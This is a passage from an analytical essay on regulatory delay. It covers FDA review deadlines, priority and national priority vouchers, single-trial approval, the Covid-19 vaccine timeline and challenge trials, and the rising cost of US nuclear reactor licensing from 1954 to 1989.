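The paper also gives an example of how to reverse such a bias. The Framingham Heart Study, which followed residents of a Massachusetts town for decades, helped to establish that high blood pressure and high cholesterol predict heart disease. Companies could then test preventive heart drugs by measuring blood pressure or cholesterol, without waiting for patients to have heart attacks. The research was publicly funded, and no company had much reason to pay for it.

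### User fees and deadlines

In the 1980s and early 1990s, the average review of a successful new drug took about 31 months, according to *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* (Olson, 2009). Faster approvals for AIDS drugs had led other patient groups to demand the same. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay the FDA to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to act on 90% of priority applications within six months and 90% of standard ones within twelve months, a limit later cut to ten. The programme expires every five years unless Congress renews it, so the FDA has a strong reason to meet its deadlines.

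Reviews became much faster, and companies launched more drugs in the United States first. Olson cites a count by Grabowski and Wang in which first launches there rose from 44 in 1982–92 to 156 in 1993–2003, while those in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Olson analyzed drugs approved from 1990 to 2001 statistically and found that faster review made a first launch in the United States 14% more likely. Other changes that came with the fees, such as more meetings between companies and reviewers during trials, raised the likelihood by 31% by the end of the first five-year term and 27% by the end of the second. The estimate for these other changes is less certain because it could include the effects of anything else that made the American market more attractive in those years.

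Earlier access also meant that Americans learned less from other countries' experience. In *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*, Olson (2013) studied side effects reported for drugs approved from 1990 to 2004. The longer a drug had been sold abroad before American approval, the fewer problems it caused afterwards. But among both novel and less novel drugs, those launched first in the United States had fewer serious reactions than those launched first abroad. Companies may have started in the United States with the drugs they were most confident about.

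The deadlines may also have affected safety. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals had begun to bunch in the last two months before a deadline. Drugs approved in those months had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, and 4.4 times the odds of acquiring the FDA's most serious type of warning. Withdrawals are rare, so the withdrawal figure is very imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff challenged some of the study's data and disputed the result.

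The difficulty of some applications doesn't explain this pattern very well. Difficult applications may take longer and difficult drugs may be riskier, but the comparison group also included drugs approved after their deadlines. Carpenter and three other colleagues found the same pattern in a 2012 study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*. Data from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that deadlines cut short the discussion at the end of a review. A deadline can therefore speed up the average review and still do harm when a few more weeks would have been useful.

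### Well-known companies and first treatments

Large companies get their drugs approved faster than small ones. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) analysed 766 new drugs submitted from 1979 to 2000, including drugs the FDA had not approved, which most earlier studies left out. It used companies' lobbying budgets to test whether political influence explained the difference, and found no consistent evidence that it did.

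The reviewers' familiarity with a company explained 30 to 55% of the advantage. Officials who fear blame for a dangerous drug prefer to wait for more information. Reviewers who have handled twenty applications from a company already know how careful its work is, so they have less to learn. Carpenter and colleagues argue that familiarity can help even a company whose safety record is slightly worse than average.

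The other main reason was early entry. The first drugs for a disease are approved faster than later ones, and large companies may be better at developing drugs for diseases with well-organised patients. Once one treatment is available, patients press less hard for the next. After the FDA approved the first AIDS drug, AZT, in 1987, political pressure for AIDS drugs declined. Later AIDS drugs were arguably better in many respects, but until 1992 they took longer to be approved. Together, familiarity and early entry explained up to 70% of the large companies' advantage.

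Both effects can unintentionally change the order in which drugs reach the market. If a small company and a large one submit equally good drugs in the same month, the large company's drug will probably go on sale first.

### Priority review and vouchers that companies can sell

Priority review is the FDA's most direct way of putting important drugs first. Soon after an application arrives, the agency decides whether the drug would be a significant improvement, and if so aims to finish its review four months earlier than usual. The shorter review can change which of two drugs is approved first only if their applications arrive within about four months of each other.

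In 2007 Congress created vouchers for priority review that companies could sell. A company receives one when it gets approval for a drug against a neglected tropical disease, and the holder can use it for any other drug. Congress later extended the vouchers to treatments for rare childhood diseases and defences against threats such as biological weapons. Prices have varied widely, and in 2015 the drug company AbbVie paid $350 million for one.

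The best-known use of a voucher changed which of two rival drugs was approved first. In 2014 Amgen applied for approval of evolocumab, a new type of cholesterol drug. Sanofi and Regeneron were about three months behind with a similar drug, alirocumab, but had bought a voucher for $67.5 million. The FDA approved alirocumab in July 2015 and evolocumab in August. Patients gained little from the change in order because the two drugs were so similar.

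There is less evidence that the voucher encourages development of the neglected drugs it is meant to reward. *Impact of the Priority Review Voucher Program on Drug Development for Rare Pediatric Diseases* (Hwang et al., 2019) found no increase in the number of such drugs entering clinical trials, though those already in early trials became more likely to move on to the next phase. A company can also earn a voucher without inventing anything. Knight Therapeutics received one in 2014 for miltefosine, a drug for the parasitic disease leishmaniasis that had been available in India for over a decade, and sold the voucher for $125 million.

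### Launch delays caused by prices

A drug can also arrive late because the company expects a low price. Danzon, Wang and Wang (2005), in *The Impact of Price Regulation on the Launch Delay of New Drugs*, followed 85 new drugs across 25 countries in the 1990s. Each drug had been launched in Britain or the United States, so it had met a strict regulator's standards. Even so, companies made only 55% of the possible launches, counting one per drug per country. The United States got 73 of the drugs, Germany 66 and Britain 64, while Portugal got 26 and Japan 13.

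The economists estimated each drug's likely earnings in each country from the prices and sales of similar drugs. Countries with lower expected prices or smaller markets got fewer drugs and waited longer for them. A low price in one country can lower prices in others, because some governments base their prices on those abroad and traders buy medicines where they are cheap and resell them elsewhere. A company may therefore launch late in Portugal, or not at all, rather than accept a price that would reduce its income in Germany.

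Twenty-nine of the drugs had a licence that took effect across the whole European Union on the same day, so any difference in their launch dates between member countries had to come from price negotiations or the company's own decisions. The results for these drugs were similar, but less precise because there were so few of them.

The influence of prices on where companies launch drugs probably strengthens the case against the FDA of the 1970s and 1980s. The United States had the largest market and no price controls, so companies had a strong commercial reason to launch there first, yet they launched many drugs in Europe first.

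### National priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced vouchers for a much faster review of drugs that serve national priorities. According to the FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, a drug can qualify if it responds to a public health crisis, is an innovative breakthrough, meets a large unmet medical need, is made in the United States or is affordable. Companies can't sell the vouchers. Reviewers start work on parts of the application before the rest arrives, and a panel of senior officials then discusses their recommendation. The FDA aims to finish the review in one to two months, and the legal standard for approval is unchanged.

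By November 2026 the agency had awarded vouchers to 22 drugs and approved 12 of them, several at least eight months sooner than usual, according to a Reuters investigation summarised in *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026). They included the first gene therapy for genetic hearing loss, but also a higher dose of semaglutide, a weight-loss drug already on sale. The first approval, in December 2025, was meant to strengthen domestic production of antibiotics.

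It's hard to tell how much difference the vouchers made because there is no good comparison group. Officials chose drugs they already thought promising, and some could have used other fast routes. The pancreatic cancer drug daraxonrasib had a voucher, for example, but the FDA approved it on a schedule typical of breakthrough cancer drugs under its existing rules. It is also too early to know whether shorter reviews missed safety problems.

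Critics have objected to both the speed and the selection. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*, a report from an industry conference. American Action Forum's *Assessing the FDA's Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* describes concerns about the scheme's legal basis and about gifts to favoured companies. Some voucher holders had met President Trump's demands for lower drug prices. The criteria are broad enough to justify almost any choice, and the commissioner or a delegated official makes the final decision, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a drug was chosen for medical or political reasons.

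The programme may already be over. Martin Makary, the commissioner who created it, left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. Reuters reported on 12 November that the agency had shelved the programme and was not advancing new applications. The health department says the pilot continues, and FDA's *FAQs* leave open the possibility of more awards. Career scientists now set the timetable for the nine drugs still in the programme. In April, after an executive order on psychedelic treatments, three companies received vouchers for drugs based on psilocybin and methylone. The FDA has not yet approved any of these drugs.

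### One main trial as the default

The move to a single main trial could save more time than the vouchers, because a second trial can take years. Congress has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997. That evidence can come from laboratory work on how the drug acts, from related diseases or from similar drugs. Prasad and Makary, the two officials behind the February announcement, put the cost of a main trial at $30 million to $150 million. They would still ask for a second trial if, for example, it was unclear exactly how the drug worked or the first trial had used a surrogate endpoint.

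The case for two trials is statistical. By Prasad and Makary's figures, a drug that does nothing has a 250 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in one trial, and about a 6 in 10,000 chance of appearing to work in two. But a good drug can fail a second trial by bad luck. Suppose 500 useful drugs and 500 useless ones are tested, and a useful drug has a 90% chance of passing each trial. With one trial, 450 useful drugs and about 12 useless ones pass. With two, 405 useful drugs pass and probably no useless ones. The second trial would keep out about 12 useless drugs and 45 useful ones, and delay all the others. A single trial looks worse if most of the candidates are useless or if the trial is badly designed.

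The agency's formal proposal is more cautious than the February article. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft published in June, explains how companies "can rely on one" trial. Whether one trial is enough depends on the strength of all the evidence. The law firm King & Spalding's summary, *FDA Signals Greater Flexibility for Single-Trial Drug Approvals* (2026), describes two ways to qualify. A company can combine an ordinary trial with strong evidence from related trials, or support one highly persuasive trial with early-stage results. A larger or longer study may still be needed to assess safety. FDA's document was still a draft in late August, and even a final version would not bind the agency.

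Former FDA officials criticised how the leadership had made and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque reported in February. In two journal articles from the same period, Makary and Prasad had described stricter trials for CAR T-cell therapies, which use a patient's modified immune cells against cancer, and a new route for treatments tailored to people with extremely rare diseases. In July the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, told Congress that neither article was FDA policy (Al-Faruque, 2026, *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles*). The agency had separately published draft guidance on the rare-disease route in February.

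A company planning a five-year trial needs to know what evidence the FDA will accept when it ends. Representative Diana DeGette complained in a statement published by the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) that the agency had reversed its advice on a gene therapy for Huntington's disease and had demanded a new trial. Such reversals can deter investment even when the general policy is to ask for less evidence.

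If the one-trial default lasts, it will help drugs for common conditions such as heart disease much more than drugs for cancer and rare diseases. About 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs approved in the previous five years had relied on a single study, according to the trade journal AJMC, and cancer and rare-disease drugs were already more likely to do so. A cancer specialist quoted in BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* had not run two trials for an approval since the 1990s. The new default would remove much of the advantage that cancer drugs had from needing one fewer large trial.

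## Covid-19 vaccines: authorised in eleven months

Priority review and vouchers take a few months off a process that still lasts years. In 2020 the US government wanted Covid-19 vaccines so urgently that it paid to develop and manufacture them before anyone knew whether they worked. Americans began receiving the first one within a year. Developing a vaccine can normally take ten years or longer, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2020).

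Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine contains messenger RNA (mRNA), genetic instructions that a person's cells use to make the spike protein found on the surface of the virus. The immune system then learns to recognise that protein. Researchers can design such a vaccine from the virus's genetic sequence alone, without growing the virus.

### Where the 342 days went

Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had settled the design of their vaccine two days later.

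| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 11 to 13 January | 2 |
| Making and testing the first batch, clearance for a human trial | 13 January to 16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 |
| Main trial, up to the application | 27 July to 30 November | 126 |
| FDA review | 30 November to 18 December | 18 |

The two days of design relied on years of earlier work. NIH and Moderna had already developed an experimental vaccine against MERS, a disease caused by a related coronavirus. According to *RNA Vaccines*, they learned from that work which protein to use and how to hold it in the right shape. Without it, the step in the first row of the table would have taken much longer.

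According to the timeline in Moderna's *Developing COVID-19 Vaccines in Record Time* (2020), manufacturing and quality testing took 42 of the next 63 days. FDA clearance and trial preparations took the other 21.

Moderna's early trials took longer than any other step, although they were small. The first tested several doses in 120 people, and the second compared two doses in 600. The company started the main trial while both were still running.

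The main trial randomly assigned about 30,400 adults to the vaccine or a placebo. Volunteers received two doses 28 days apart, and the trial counted only illnesses that began at least 14 days after the second. The follow-up figures in FDA's *Emergency Use Authorization (EUA) for an Unapproved Product Review Memorandum* (2020) imply that the typical volunteer joined about 30 days after the trial opened, waited 28 days for the second dose, and then had nine weeks of follow-up by 25 November.

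The researchers also had to wait for volunteers to catch the virus. They planned a final analysis once 151 people had fallen ill, with interim analyses at 53 and 106 cases. *Progress and Pitfalls in the Quest for Effective SARS-CoV-2 (COVID-19) Vaccines* describes some scientists' concern that lockdowns would suppress the virus so well that trials would drag on. Instead, the American epidemic got much worse that autumn. The trial had 95 cases by 7 November and 196 by 21 November. Of those 196 people, 185 had received the placebo and 11 the vaccine, so the vaccine prevented about 94% of cases.

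The 95 cases had already shown almost the same efficacy, but the typical volunteer had then been followed for only seven weeks after the second dose. The FDA wanted two months, because vaccine side effects generally begin within six weeks. By November, therefore, safety follow-up was delaying authorisation more than the wait for infections was.

The FDA's review took about 5% of the total time. Its staff checked the trial data and manufacturing information, outside advisers met on 17 December, and the agency authorised the vaccine the next day. It had taken three weeks to review the similar vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech, which it authorised on 11 December (Mezher, *FDA authorizes Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use*, 2020). Britain had cleared that vaccine nine days earlier, on 2 December. The gap was small compared with the old drug lag, but the White House had been pressing the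 FDA for weeks to move faster, according to Fortune (2020).

### What ran in parallel, and who paid

In May 2020 the US government launched Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between its health and defence departments. The programme backed six vaccines based on three different technologies, in case some failed. GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) reports that the companies saved time by running early and late trials at once, and that at least half of them put off some animal studies or relied on results from earlier vaccines of the same type. One company told GAO that it reviewed its phase 2 data in three weeks before starting phase 3, instead of the usual six months. Another didn't look for the lowest effective dose, and accepted that it might be giving people more vaccine than they needed.

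All six companies first ran a small trial, collecting some data on safety and immune response from a few volunteers before giving their vaccines to thousands.

The most expensive shortcut was to start large-scale manufacturing before the trials had finished. Companies normally wait, because the doses are worthless if the vaccine fails. The government took on much of that risk. It awarded Moderna up to $483 million in April 2020 and helped to fund the company's main trial, and by the end of the year it had committed about $13 billion to vaccines across the programme. This money also removed most of licensing's deterrent effect, because companies no longer had to risk their own money on getting approval.

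Manufacturing became the next bottleneck. By 31 January 2021, companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. One manufacturer was waiting 4 to 12 weeks for supplies that, before the pandemic, were usually available within a week.

### Emergency use authorisation

During a declared emergency, the FDA can allow the use of a product it has not approved if four conditions are met. The disease must be serious or life-threatening, and there must be no adequate approved alternative available. The known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks. It must also be reasonable to believe that the product "may be effective", whereas for full approval a company has to demonstrate that the product works.

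The legal minimum is low, but the FDA asked for much more from Covid-19 vaccines because millions of healthy people would take them. In October 2020 it told companies it expected at least one phase 3 trial with an estimated efficacy of 50% or more, and enough cases to make an efficacy below 30% unlikely. At least half the participants had to be followed for two months or more after their last dose. The agency also wanted well over 3,000 people followed for at least a month for serious side effects, and evidence that the factories could make the vaccine consistently.

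On efficacy, emergency authorisation came close to the standard for a full licence. The main concession was a shorter follow-up. A licence application for a vaccine typically includes at least six months of safety data on everyone in the trial. Moderna enrolled its last volunteers in late October 2020, so it could not have had those data before late May 2021. Emergency authorisation therefore saved at least five months, not counting any difference in review time. Moderna applied for its full licence in August 2021, and the FDA's *BLA Clinical Review Memorandum* (2022) is dated 28 January 2022, five months later.

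Because the vaccines were authorised so quickly, regulators did not yet know how long protection would last. *Safety and Efficacy of the BNT162b2 mRNA Covid-19 Vaccine through 6 Months* (2021) notes that nobody had data beyond two months when regulators first authorised the Pfizer vaccine. Authorisation also made longer-term data harder to collect, because volunteers on the placebo had a good reason to leave the trial and get vaccinated. The FDA asked companies to plan for this.

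A longer trial would have done little to reveal very rare side effects, such as severe allergic reactions. Soon after vaccinations began, doctors reported these reactions at a rate of 11.1 per million doses of the Pfizer vaccine and 2.5 per million of Moderna's.

### Russia and China did not wait for the main trials

Russia registered its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after testing it in 76 people. That was four months before the first American authorisation, roughly the time a country could save by not waiting for a phase 3 result. Russia gained little from registering early because it had few doses that autumn. Mass vaccination began in Moscow on 5 December, three days before it began in Britain.

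The vaccine itself turned out well. In February 2021 its developers reported an efficacy of 91.6%, though outside scientists questioned inconsistencies in the data. Later that month, about six in ten Russians told the Levada Center, an independent pollster, that they were unwilling to take it. The early registration may have contributed to this distrust, but many Russians distrusted the authorities anyway, and many people in other countries refused vaccines that had completed full trials.

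China allowed its armed forces to use one vaccine in June 2020 and began giving two others, made by Sinopharm and Sinovac, to selected workers in July. About a million people had received Sinopharm's vaccines by November. China had so little Covid-19 that the companies had to run their main trials abroad. Sinopharm's vaccine proved about 79% effective. Sinovac's was about 51% effective against symptomatic illness in a Brazilian trial, barely above the FDA's threshold. The Brazilian institute running that trial had announced an efficacy of 78% a few days earlier, using a narrower definition of illness, and the revision damaged confidence in the vaccine.

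All three vaccines did some good, so neither country suffered the disaster critics had feared. But in the summer of 2020 officials could not have known whether the vaccine they were authorising had an efficacy of 92%, 51% or zero.

### The dispute over human challenge trials

In a human challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a vaccine or a placebo and then deliberately infect them. This takes far fewer people than an ordinary trial, and researchers don't have to wait for volunteers to catch the disease naturally. In March 2020, Eyal, Lipsitch and Smith proposed replacing conventional phase 3 trials of Covid-19 vaccines with challenge trials (*Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure*). They thought this could save many months. Volunteers would risk severe illness or death, but faster vaccination could prevent many more deaths. Supporters compared the danger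 to young, healthy volunteers with that of donating an organ, which doctors already allow.

Opponents replied that doctors had no reliable treatment for a volunteer who became seriously ill, whereas challenge trials for typhoid can rely on an antibiotic. It was also doubtful whether volunteers could give informed consent to infection with a virus that scientists had known for only a few months.

Challenge trials also faced a scientific objection. They typically involve about 100 young, healthy adults, so their results may not apply to the elderly people who most need a vaccine. Some past vaccines have made a later infection worse, and a short trial could miss this if it happened only as immunity faded. *Vaccine-enhanced disease* also gives an argument for challenge trials. If a vaccine had this effect soon after vaccination, a challenge trial would expose far fewer people to it than a trial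 with tens of thousands of participants, and doctors would be on hand to treat them.

Estimates of the time lost vary widely. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites a study that put the time saved at one to eight months, and the benefit at 720,000 to 5.76 million years of life. The benefit is 720,000 years of life for each month saved, so the range depends on the number of months. A saving of eight months is not credible for emergency authorisation, because it would move the FDA's first authorisation to April 2020, when Moderna's vaccine had been in human trials for only a few weeks.

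A saving of one or two months is more plausible, but only if the FDA had also relaxed its other requirements. With two doses 28 days apart, a two-week wait and a few weeks of observation, a challenge trial would have taken about two months. Researchers could have run one in early summer, alongside the phase 2 trial, and known by August or September whether the vaccine worked in young adults. The FDA would still have wanted two months of safety data from thousands of people. To save much time, the company would also have had to start a large safety trial earlier, or the FDA would have had to accept less follow-up.

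Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, attributes the rarity of challenge trials to ethical concerns, enforced by the boards that oversee research on people. He also doubts that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling vaccines two months sooner, since demand was not changing that quickly. The companies had little reason to fight for a method that might have ruined their reputations.

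Researchers in Britain ran the first Covid-19 challenge study in 2021, after regulators had authorised several vaccines. They infected unvaccinated volunteers to learn about the disease, not to test a vaccine. None of the volunteers became seriously ill, though some had a lasting loss of smell. The infectious disease physician Angela Huttner, quoted in Gavi's *Mixed Lessons from Intentionally Infecting People with Covid-19*, thought the results were too meagre to justify the risk. Her criticism is fair for a study in 2021, but it would hardly apply to a vaccine trial in the summer of 2020, when an early answer would have been far more useful.

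### What a delay would have cost

Mulligan used two methods to estimate what a six-month delay to the vaccines would cost the United States. The simpler one is based on deaths. He assumed that Covid-19 killed 500,000 Americans a year, that a vaccine would prevent 90% of these deaths, and that each death cost $2.1 million. He used this figure rather than the usual American one of about $10 million because most of those who died were old or ill and had fewer years left. On these assumptions, the deaths that a vaccine would have prevented in six months cost $0.47 trillion.

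The other method adds what people gave up to avoid infection, such as work, schooling and medical appointments. Mulligan put the cost of shutting down all non-essential activity for six months at $4.3 trillion, and assumed a vaccine would recover part of it by raising private production by 3 to 10%. Including the deaths a vaccine would still prevent once people went out more, the total is $0.68 to $2.05 trillion. Most of that range comes from the assumption about production, which is a guess. Officials also kept some schools closed for reasons that had little to do with the FDA.

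Scaled to the 18 days of the Moderna review, these figures imply a cost of roughly $50 billion to $200 billion. That assumes every later vaccination would also have happened 18 days sooner, which is doubtful because factories could not keep up with demand. But the estimate could also be too low, because the first doses went to health workers and elderly people, and Americans were dying that winter at about twice the rate Mulligan assumed.

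Mulligan chose six months for illustration and did not measure any delay that the FDA caused. Six months is close to the extra time a full licence would have required, so his estimate is more useful for valuing emergency authorisation than for estimating the cost of the review that took place.

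## US reactor licensing from 1954 to 1989

American electricity companies that built reactors before the 1990s had to finish each power station before they could get a licence to run it, and the safety requirements could change during construction. They took this risk mostly with money from investors and lenders. Covid-19 vaccine makers took a similar risk when they produced millions of doses before they had permission to sell any, but the US government carried most of it.

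Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) as both promoter and regulator of the industry. For most of the next decade the AEC helped pay for small prototypes. In December 1963, General Electric agreed to build a much larger reactor at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, for a fixed price of $132 per kilowatt of capacity. At that price nuclear power was cheaper than coal there, even without a subsidy. *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power* (Montgomery and Quirk, 1978) counts 13 fixed-price contracts by mid-1966. Manufacturers lost heavily on them, and in June 1966 General Electric stopped offering complete plants at a fixed price. Electricity companies ordered 21 reactors that year and 31 the next, and increasingly paid for any cost overruns themselves.

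### A permit for a third of a design

Under two-step licensing, the preliminary design that a company submitted for its construction permit covered only 30 to 35% of the reactor, according to *Delays in Nuclear Reactor Licensing and Construction* (Ehrlich, 1979), a study for the Congressional Budget Office. The regulator approved the rest during construction.

Regulators could also require changes to a reactor after they had approved its design or after it was built. The rules allowed such a change, called a backfit, only if it brought "substantial additional protection". New fire rules after a blaze at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama cost about $1 million per reactor, which was little for a plant that cost over $1.2 billion. But the owner of the Indian Point plant in New York chose to close it rather than add an emergency cooling system.

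A design change costs far more during construction than before it. An engineer might take a day to move a cable tray away from a pipe on a drawing, but in a half-built plant, workers may have to tear out the tray, refit the cables and wait for a new inspection while other crews stand idle.

The review for the second step, the operating licence, ran alongside construction, so a slow review did no harm if the plant was still unfinished. But a problem at the end could be very expensive. In 1979, a virtually complete reactor at Diablo Canyon in California was waiting while regulators looked again at an earthquake fault two miles away, which nobody had known about when construction began.

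### How the requirements tightened

Until the late 1960s, few people outside the industry took part in licensing. From about 1968, opponents intervened in most hearings, but they rarely won. *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (Benson 2022) reports that the economist Linda Cohen classified their objections and found that hearing boards rejected or set aside 89 of 103 objections about safety or the environment and granted only four major ones. Even so, licensing took about 11 months longer when opponents questioned whether a plant could prevent or contain an accident, and about six months longer when they challenged the environmental review. Procedural objections made no measurable difference, which fits Cohen's view that delays came mainly from unresolved questions of substance.

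The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from 1970, required federal agencies to consider the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC had largely confined itself to radiation and relied on other agencies to assess other effects. Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued, and in July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to prepare its own environmental impact statement for each plant and weigh the plant against alternatives, such as other fuels and other sites.

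The ruling applied to plants already awaiting licenses. Davis (2018) quotes the AEC's estimate that the ruling affected 66 applications covering 97 reactors (*Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 3*). Benson found that construction permits issued before the ruling took an average of 14 months. Applications pending at the time took 40 months, and later ones took 33.

The ruling didn't cause all of this. Waiting times had been rising since the late 1960s. Davis's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 5* (2019) reports that the AEC described a 17-month halt in major licensing decisions that ended in May 1972, so by that account the halt began about half a year before the ruling. By the end of 1973, the AEC had cut the environmental review to an average of less than ten months.

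Meanwhile the AEC was losing its reputation as an honest regulator. In January 1972 it opened hearings on emergency cooling systems, which are meant to stop a damaged reactor from melting. The hearings lasted 18 months and produced 20,000 pages of testimony. Critics accused the AEC of suppressing doubts among its own engineers. The AEC adopted new standards and, unusually, applied them to reactors already licensed. Congress then abolished the AEC, and in 1975 its regulatory work passed to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had no duty to promote nuclear power.

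On 28 March 1979, part of the core melted in a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped. The roughly two million people living within 50 miles received an average dose about a sixth of that from a chest X-ray, according to *It's the Regulation, Stupid*, a Breakthrough Institute essay by Ted Nordhaus, who favours nuclear power. The NRC stopped issuing licences until February 1980. It then introduced hundreds of new requirements, on matters ranging from containment to backup cooling, and applied them to operating plants, plants under construction and new applications. About a third of the American fleet was under construction at the time, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*.

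In the 1980s, some states that opposed a plant found another way to use the second licensing step. The NRC required an evacuation plan before it would license a finished plant, and these states refused to help write one.

### Where the time went before Three Mile Island

By the late 1970s, a reactor took 10 to 11 years from planning to operation, compared with 6 or 7 a decade earlier. To find out why, Ehrlich examined 24 projects that had recently received construction permits and 84 reactors under construction in August 1977. He compared each with its target date and attributed the delays to particular causes.

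The 24 projects took 10 months longer than the NRC's 21-month target for a permit. Unresolved safety and environmental questions accounted for about six months of the delay, and so did public participation. The two overlapped because opponents often raised the same questions as the staff. Basic changes to the reactor design delayed eight projects, geology delayed seven, and doubts about the need for the power delayed only one.

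Construction slipped much further, by an average of 26 months, and mostly for other reasons.

| Source of construction delay | Months per reactor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of electricity demand | 7.1 | 27% |
| Difficulty raising money | 5.0 | 19% |
| Regulators, courts and referendums | 5.0 | 19% |
| Project management | 4.7 | 18% |
| Unknown | 2.3 | 9% |
| Labour | 1.0 | 4% |
| Materials and equipment | 1.0 | 4% |

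The NRC was responsible for only about two of the 26 months, including backfits. Court decisions and state votes accounted for the rest of the public-sector share. In 1976, for example, Missouri voters barred electricity companies from charging customers for plants still under construction, and the owner of two reactors at Callaway had to postpone them. Ehrlich concluded that changes in federal law could address about a third of the total delay in licensing and construction.

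These figures are a poor measure of the total effect of licensing. Ehrlich measured delay against the companies' own target dates, which already allowed for the rules in force when construction began. If new rules stretched the planned construction time from five years to seven, the extra two years don't appear in the table. The data also end before Three Mile Island, when the reactors in the sample were on average only 27% complete.

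The causes of delay were also hard to separate because they could overlap. At the Catawba plant, the company postponed construction because it ran short of money, but the NRC's review of the emergency cooling system would have delayed the plant anyway. Conversely, a company that no longer needed the electricity had little reason to hurry a safety review.

### The cost record

The US Energy Information Administration's 1986 study *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* covered 75 plants begun between 1966 and 1977. The table gives the overnight cost, which excludes interest.

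| Construction began | Estimated cost | Actual cost | Estimated months | Actual months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 52 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

*Overnight cost per kilowatt in 1982 dollars. The estimates date from the start of construction, and a few of the later plants were only about 90% complete.*

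The real cost of building a nuclear plant, including financing charges, rose from about $700 per kilowatt for the earliest plants to about $3,100 for those begun in 1974–75. Three-quarters of the increase came from using more labour, materials and equipment, and a quarter from interest and price rises during construction.

Other things being equal, a plant's overnight cost, which excludes interest, was about 9% higher than that of a plant begun a year earlier. The Energy Information Administration attributed this increase to the rules in force when construction began, minus any savings from the industry's learning. Plants that took longer to build also had higher overnight costs. Backfits or poor management could explain this, but the agency could not separate their effects. Unlike Ehrlich's study, the agency therefore gave no separate shares for regulation, labour, equipment, finance or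 demand.

Management clearly affected construction costs. Utilities that ran their own construction projects built plants for about 35% less than those that hired an outside firm, and only the utilities that ran their own projects seem to have reduced their costs with experience.

### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a company builds a plant that costs $1 billion before interest, spending the money evenly over six years and borrowing at 10%. It owes about $1.35 billion when the plant is complete. If it then waits a year for its operating licence, it owes another $135 million. A year's stoppage halfway through construction would add about $77 million. A year's delay before construction, when the company has spent only a little on planning, would add a few million.

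Inflation reduces the real cost of borrowing. If prices rise by 7% a year, a 10% loan costs the borrower less than 3% in real terms, and the year's wait at the end costs about $38 million rather than $135 million. Real interest rates were negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981, which helps explain why interest contributed so little to the rise in real costs. After 1981 real rates were high, and long construction times became much more expensive.

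The company also has to replace the electricity the plant isn't producing. Ehrlich included this when he estimated that a month's delay cost $10.6 million during construction and $8.9 million before it. But $6.1 million of the $8.9 million was inflation in construction prices, much of which wasn't a real loss because other prices were rising too. Interest was only $250,000. Waiting for a construction permit was therefore fairly cheap for a company that could do without the power, but changes to a half-built plant could cost far more.

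### The dispute over the cause

The energy analyst Charles Komanoff and the physicist Bernard Cohen agreed that tighter regulation had made reactors much more expensive, but disagreed about whether the public had benefited. Cohen argued in 1990 that regulation had roughly quadrupled the cost of a plant for little benefit. Komanoff argued in 1981 that rules had to tighten as the industry grew. If each reactor has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, ten reactors will have about one accident a century, but 100 reactors will have about one a decade. To keep accidents equally rare, regulators have to make each reactor ten times safer.

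There is some evidence that the scrutiny improved safety. Benson found that reactors whose operating-licence reviews took 10% longer later had about 4% fewer reported safety incidents. The comparison allows for differences in design and age, but it can't establish that longer reviews caused the improvement. It also covers minor incidents, which may not be a good guide to the risk of a meltdown.

The argument about costs has centred on Three Mile Island. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. American reactors under construction at the time of the accident and finished afterwards had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones and took 2.2 times as long to build. Nordhaus has since argued that costs rose in two steps, each after a major change in the rules. Reactors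 completed after the rule changes that followed Calvert Cliffs cost about 25% more than earlier ones and took over two years longer to build.

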